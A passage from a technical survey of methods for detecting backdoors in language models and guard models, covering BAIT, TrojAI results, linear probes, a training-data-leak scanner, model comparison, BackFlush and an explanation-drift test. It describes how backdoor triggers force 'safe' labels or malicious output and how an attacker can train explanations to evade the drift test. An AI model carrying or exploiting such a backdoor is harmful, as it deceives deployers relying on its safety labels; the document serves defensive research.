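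These experiments directly test backdoored guard models, and they suggest that the result of trigger inversion depends heavily on how easily the model is fooled in general. A deployer can estimate this before starting a search by inserting a few hundred random tokens into unsafe messages. If most of the tokens change the label, trigger inversion is unlikely to settle whether the model has a backdoor.

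### Recovering the attacker's output

For models that write free text, the attacker's output can be easier to find than the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, relies on the fact that training a model to produce a fixed target sentence makes each token in it a strong predictor of the next. Given the first token, a backdoored model may therefore complete the sentence even without the trigger.

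To check a model for a backdoor, a tester can give it three unrelated requests: name two national parks, suggest a meal for children, and report the news. The tester adds the word "Click" after each request, as if the model had begun its answer with it. A clean model continues in three different ways, but a model trained to advertise a malicious link continues with that link each time.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target. For each one, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over a small set of clean prompts, 20 by default, and follows the most likely continuations. It drops a candidate when these probabilities are spread over too many tokens, and flags the model if some sequence remains highly probable across the prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this means trying 32,000 first tokens instead of all 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets.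 The method needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models with six kinds of attack, while the methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. Most of these tests used a target sentence that was the same for every input.

BAIT is poorly suited to ordinary guard models. A one-token target, such as "safe", has no second token for the method to predict. A longer label doesn't help much, because a clean guard model also completes its standard answers with near certainty. The method could still be useful if the attacker trained the guard model to add a fixed justification after the label.

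### TrojAI's language-model round

BAIT also had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in TrojAI's April 2024 round, the programme's first on large language models, as did the best detectors from three other teams. The triggers and target responses in this round were fixed strings, and NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute then ran each team's best detector on 12 models that NIST had rejected because their backdoors were weaker. Reese and colleagues report that the results of the four previously perfect detectors varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In the same researchers' test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had barely affected detection.

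Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but the drop is a reason to be cautious about perfect scores. Backdoors counted as "weaker" if no trigger reached a 95% success rate, so some may still have worked most of the time.

The same institute had more success recognising triggered inputs at run time. It used linear probes, which classify an input by the direction of the model's internal vector, on 40 models trained for the round. The researchers built each probe by subtracting the average vector for inputs that left the backdoor inactive from the average for inputs that activated it. Probes at the best layer for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth layer.

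Probes scored a near-perfect 0.998 when training had placed the target response directly after the trigger, but averaged 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. A guard model usually reads the rest of the message and an instruction before it gives its label, so probing one may be closer to the harder case. Building a probe also requires examples of triggered inputs, so a deployer can use one only after someone has discovered an attack.

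### Scanners that look for leaked training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither a known trigger nor a known target. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the formatting text that normally comes just before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
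2. Find strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts and score its effect. A trigger should receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change it from what the model would normally write.
4. Test whether any of the ten best strings substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on most of the fixed-sentence models.

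| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected by the scanner | Detected by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% |

BAIT did less well here than in its developers' tests, partly because it often settled on a string that scored higher than the real target. (Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of models only if each group had one more model than the table lists, so the comparison may not be exact.)

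Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on models that generate text. The first two steps might also work on a guard model, since it could have memorised poisoned messages in the same way. The third step would need changes, because a guard model's answer is already highly predictable without a trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and a label is such a response. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

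Not every backdoored model leaks its training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

### Comparing the download with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They first train the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which should teach it the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and look for those where the vectors differ most.

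This method can reveal triggers defined by meaning rather than by a particular string. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. Prompts on related subjects also produced large differences, which gives a person reading the top results a clue to the trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for eight backdoored models and scored how many relevant groups came near the top. The top-ten scores were between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.01 to 0.02. But the researchers had specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts, and a deployer's collection might not. The scores also measure how well the groups were ranked, and don't give a cut-off for deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

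If a guard model was fine-tuned from a public language model, that public model could serve as the clean model. Training an eight-billion-parameter copy takes a lot of compute, but the deployer needs only one copy instead of 100 reference models.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also searched for triggers with a particular meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do. This is a reasonable assumption for a guard model, because a backdoor would almost certainly make it label harmful content "safe". Their methods found the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

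*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how easily they learn a new backdoor. The deployer makes up a trigger and a harmful response, then measures the loss of the suspect model and a clean model on examples that pair the two. The method flags the suspect model if its loss is lower than the clean model's by more than a set amount. The idea is that a model with one backdoor has already learned to connect triggers with harmful output.

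The evidence for this test is a set of loss curves for Llama-3.2-1B. The backdoored model started with a lower loss than the clean one, and the gap was similar whether the model had one backdoor or nine. Rachapudi and colleagues report no detection rate or false positive rate. They also call the method knowledge-free and criticise other defences for depending on clean models, although their own detection test needs one.

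The test probably would not work on a guard model. The backdoored model may have had a lower loss only because it had learned to write hateful or false statements like those in the new examples. But a guard model's harmful output is the word "safe", which both clean and backdoored versions have learned to produce.

The repair method in *BackFlush* has better support. It trains the model on unrelated extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, which also disrupts the backdoor. It cut attack success rates from 93–99% to below 1% in three language models, but these models answered trivia questions rather than classifying text.

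### Checking the explanation against the message

A guard model can generate an explanation for its label, which a BERT classifier can't do. Liu and Zou use this explanation to check each input at run time. Their main test is whether the explanation relates to the message, not whether it supports the label.

The deployer requests a label and a short summary of the reasons, then computes

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, text similarity).

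Word overlap is the share of the summary's content words that occur in the message. Text similarity compares the summary with each clause of the message and takes the best match, giving more weight to distinctive words. If four of a summary's five content words occur in the message, the overlap is 0.8 and the drift is at most 0.2. If only one of the five occurs there and the text similarity is 0.1, the drift is 0.8.

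The test works because ordinary poisoning changes only the labels. When the trigger forces a label that the text doesn't support, the model hasn't learned to write a reason for it, and its summary tends not to match the text. The deployer sets a separate threshold for each predicted label so that about 5% of clean texts exceed it. Liu and Zou used 256 clean texts across all labels, so the threshold for a rare label may be based on only a few examples.

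The tests covered classifiers built on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with four kinds of inserted trigger. Each row of the table gives the range over the eight combinations of model and trigger.

| Dataset | ROC-AUC | Attacks that got through | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.995–1.000 | 0–0.7% | 2.2–3.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.996–1.000 | 0–0.6% | 1.7–3.2% |
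| Questions | 0.999–1.000 | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 0.983–0.995 | 1.3–1.9% | 2.5–3.7% |
| News | 0.749–0.996 | 1.0–50.3% | 2.2–3.7% |

These results are much better than ONION's on the same classifiers. The one bad result was on the Qwen news classifier, where half the attacks with a trigger in ordinary-sounding context succeeded. The same kind of trigger succeeded only 1% of the time on Mistral. The Jigsaw backdoor made the classifier label comments as toxic, so that test doesn't measure how well the method catches abusive comments that a trigger gets past the classifier.

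Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason about its answer, then checks whether the reasoning supports that answer. It worked badly, missing between 89% and 100% of attacks on Jigsaw, although tied scores often kept it from flagging as many texts as the 5% limit allowed. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong label, so reasoning that supports a label is weak evidence that the label is right.

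An attacker who knows about the drift test can train the model to give explanations that use words from the message. Liu and Zou tried this on the Qwen news classifier, and the test's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. Even with the threshold loosened to flag 10% of clean texts, the test missed 69% to 92% of attacks.

A second test checks inputs that pass the first. The model must quote the passages that justify its label. The deployer then has it classify the quotes alone, the message without the quotes, and up to five separate parts of the message, and flags the input if the answers disagree too much. Adding this test raised the ROC-AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46% to 63% of attacks still got through at the 10% setting.

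The second test requires several more model runs for each message, and it relies on the suspect model to check its own answers. If the model quotes the trigger sentence as its evidence, the trigger may produce the same false label when the model classifies the quote. Liu and Zou suggest that a different model could check the answers, though this would require more resources.
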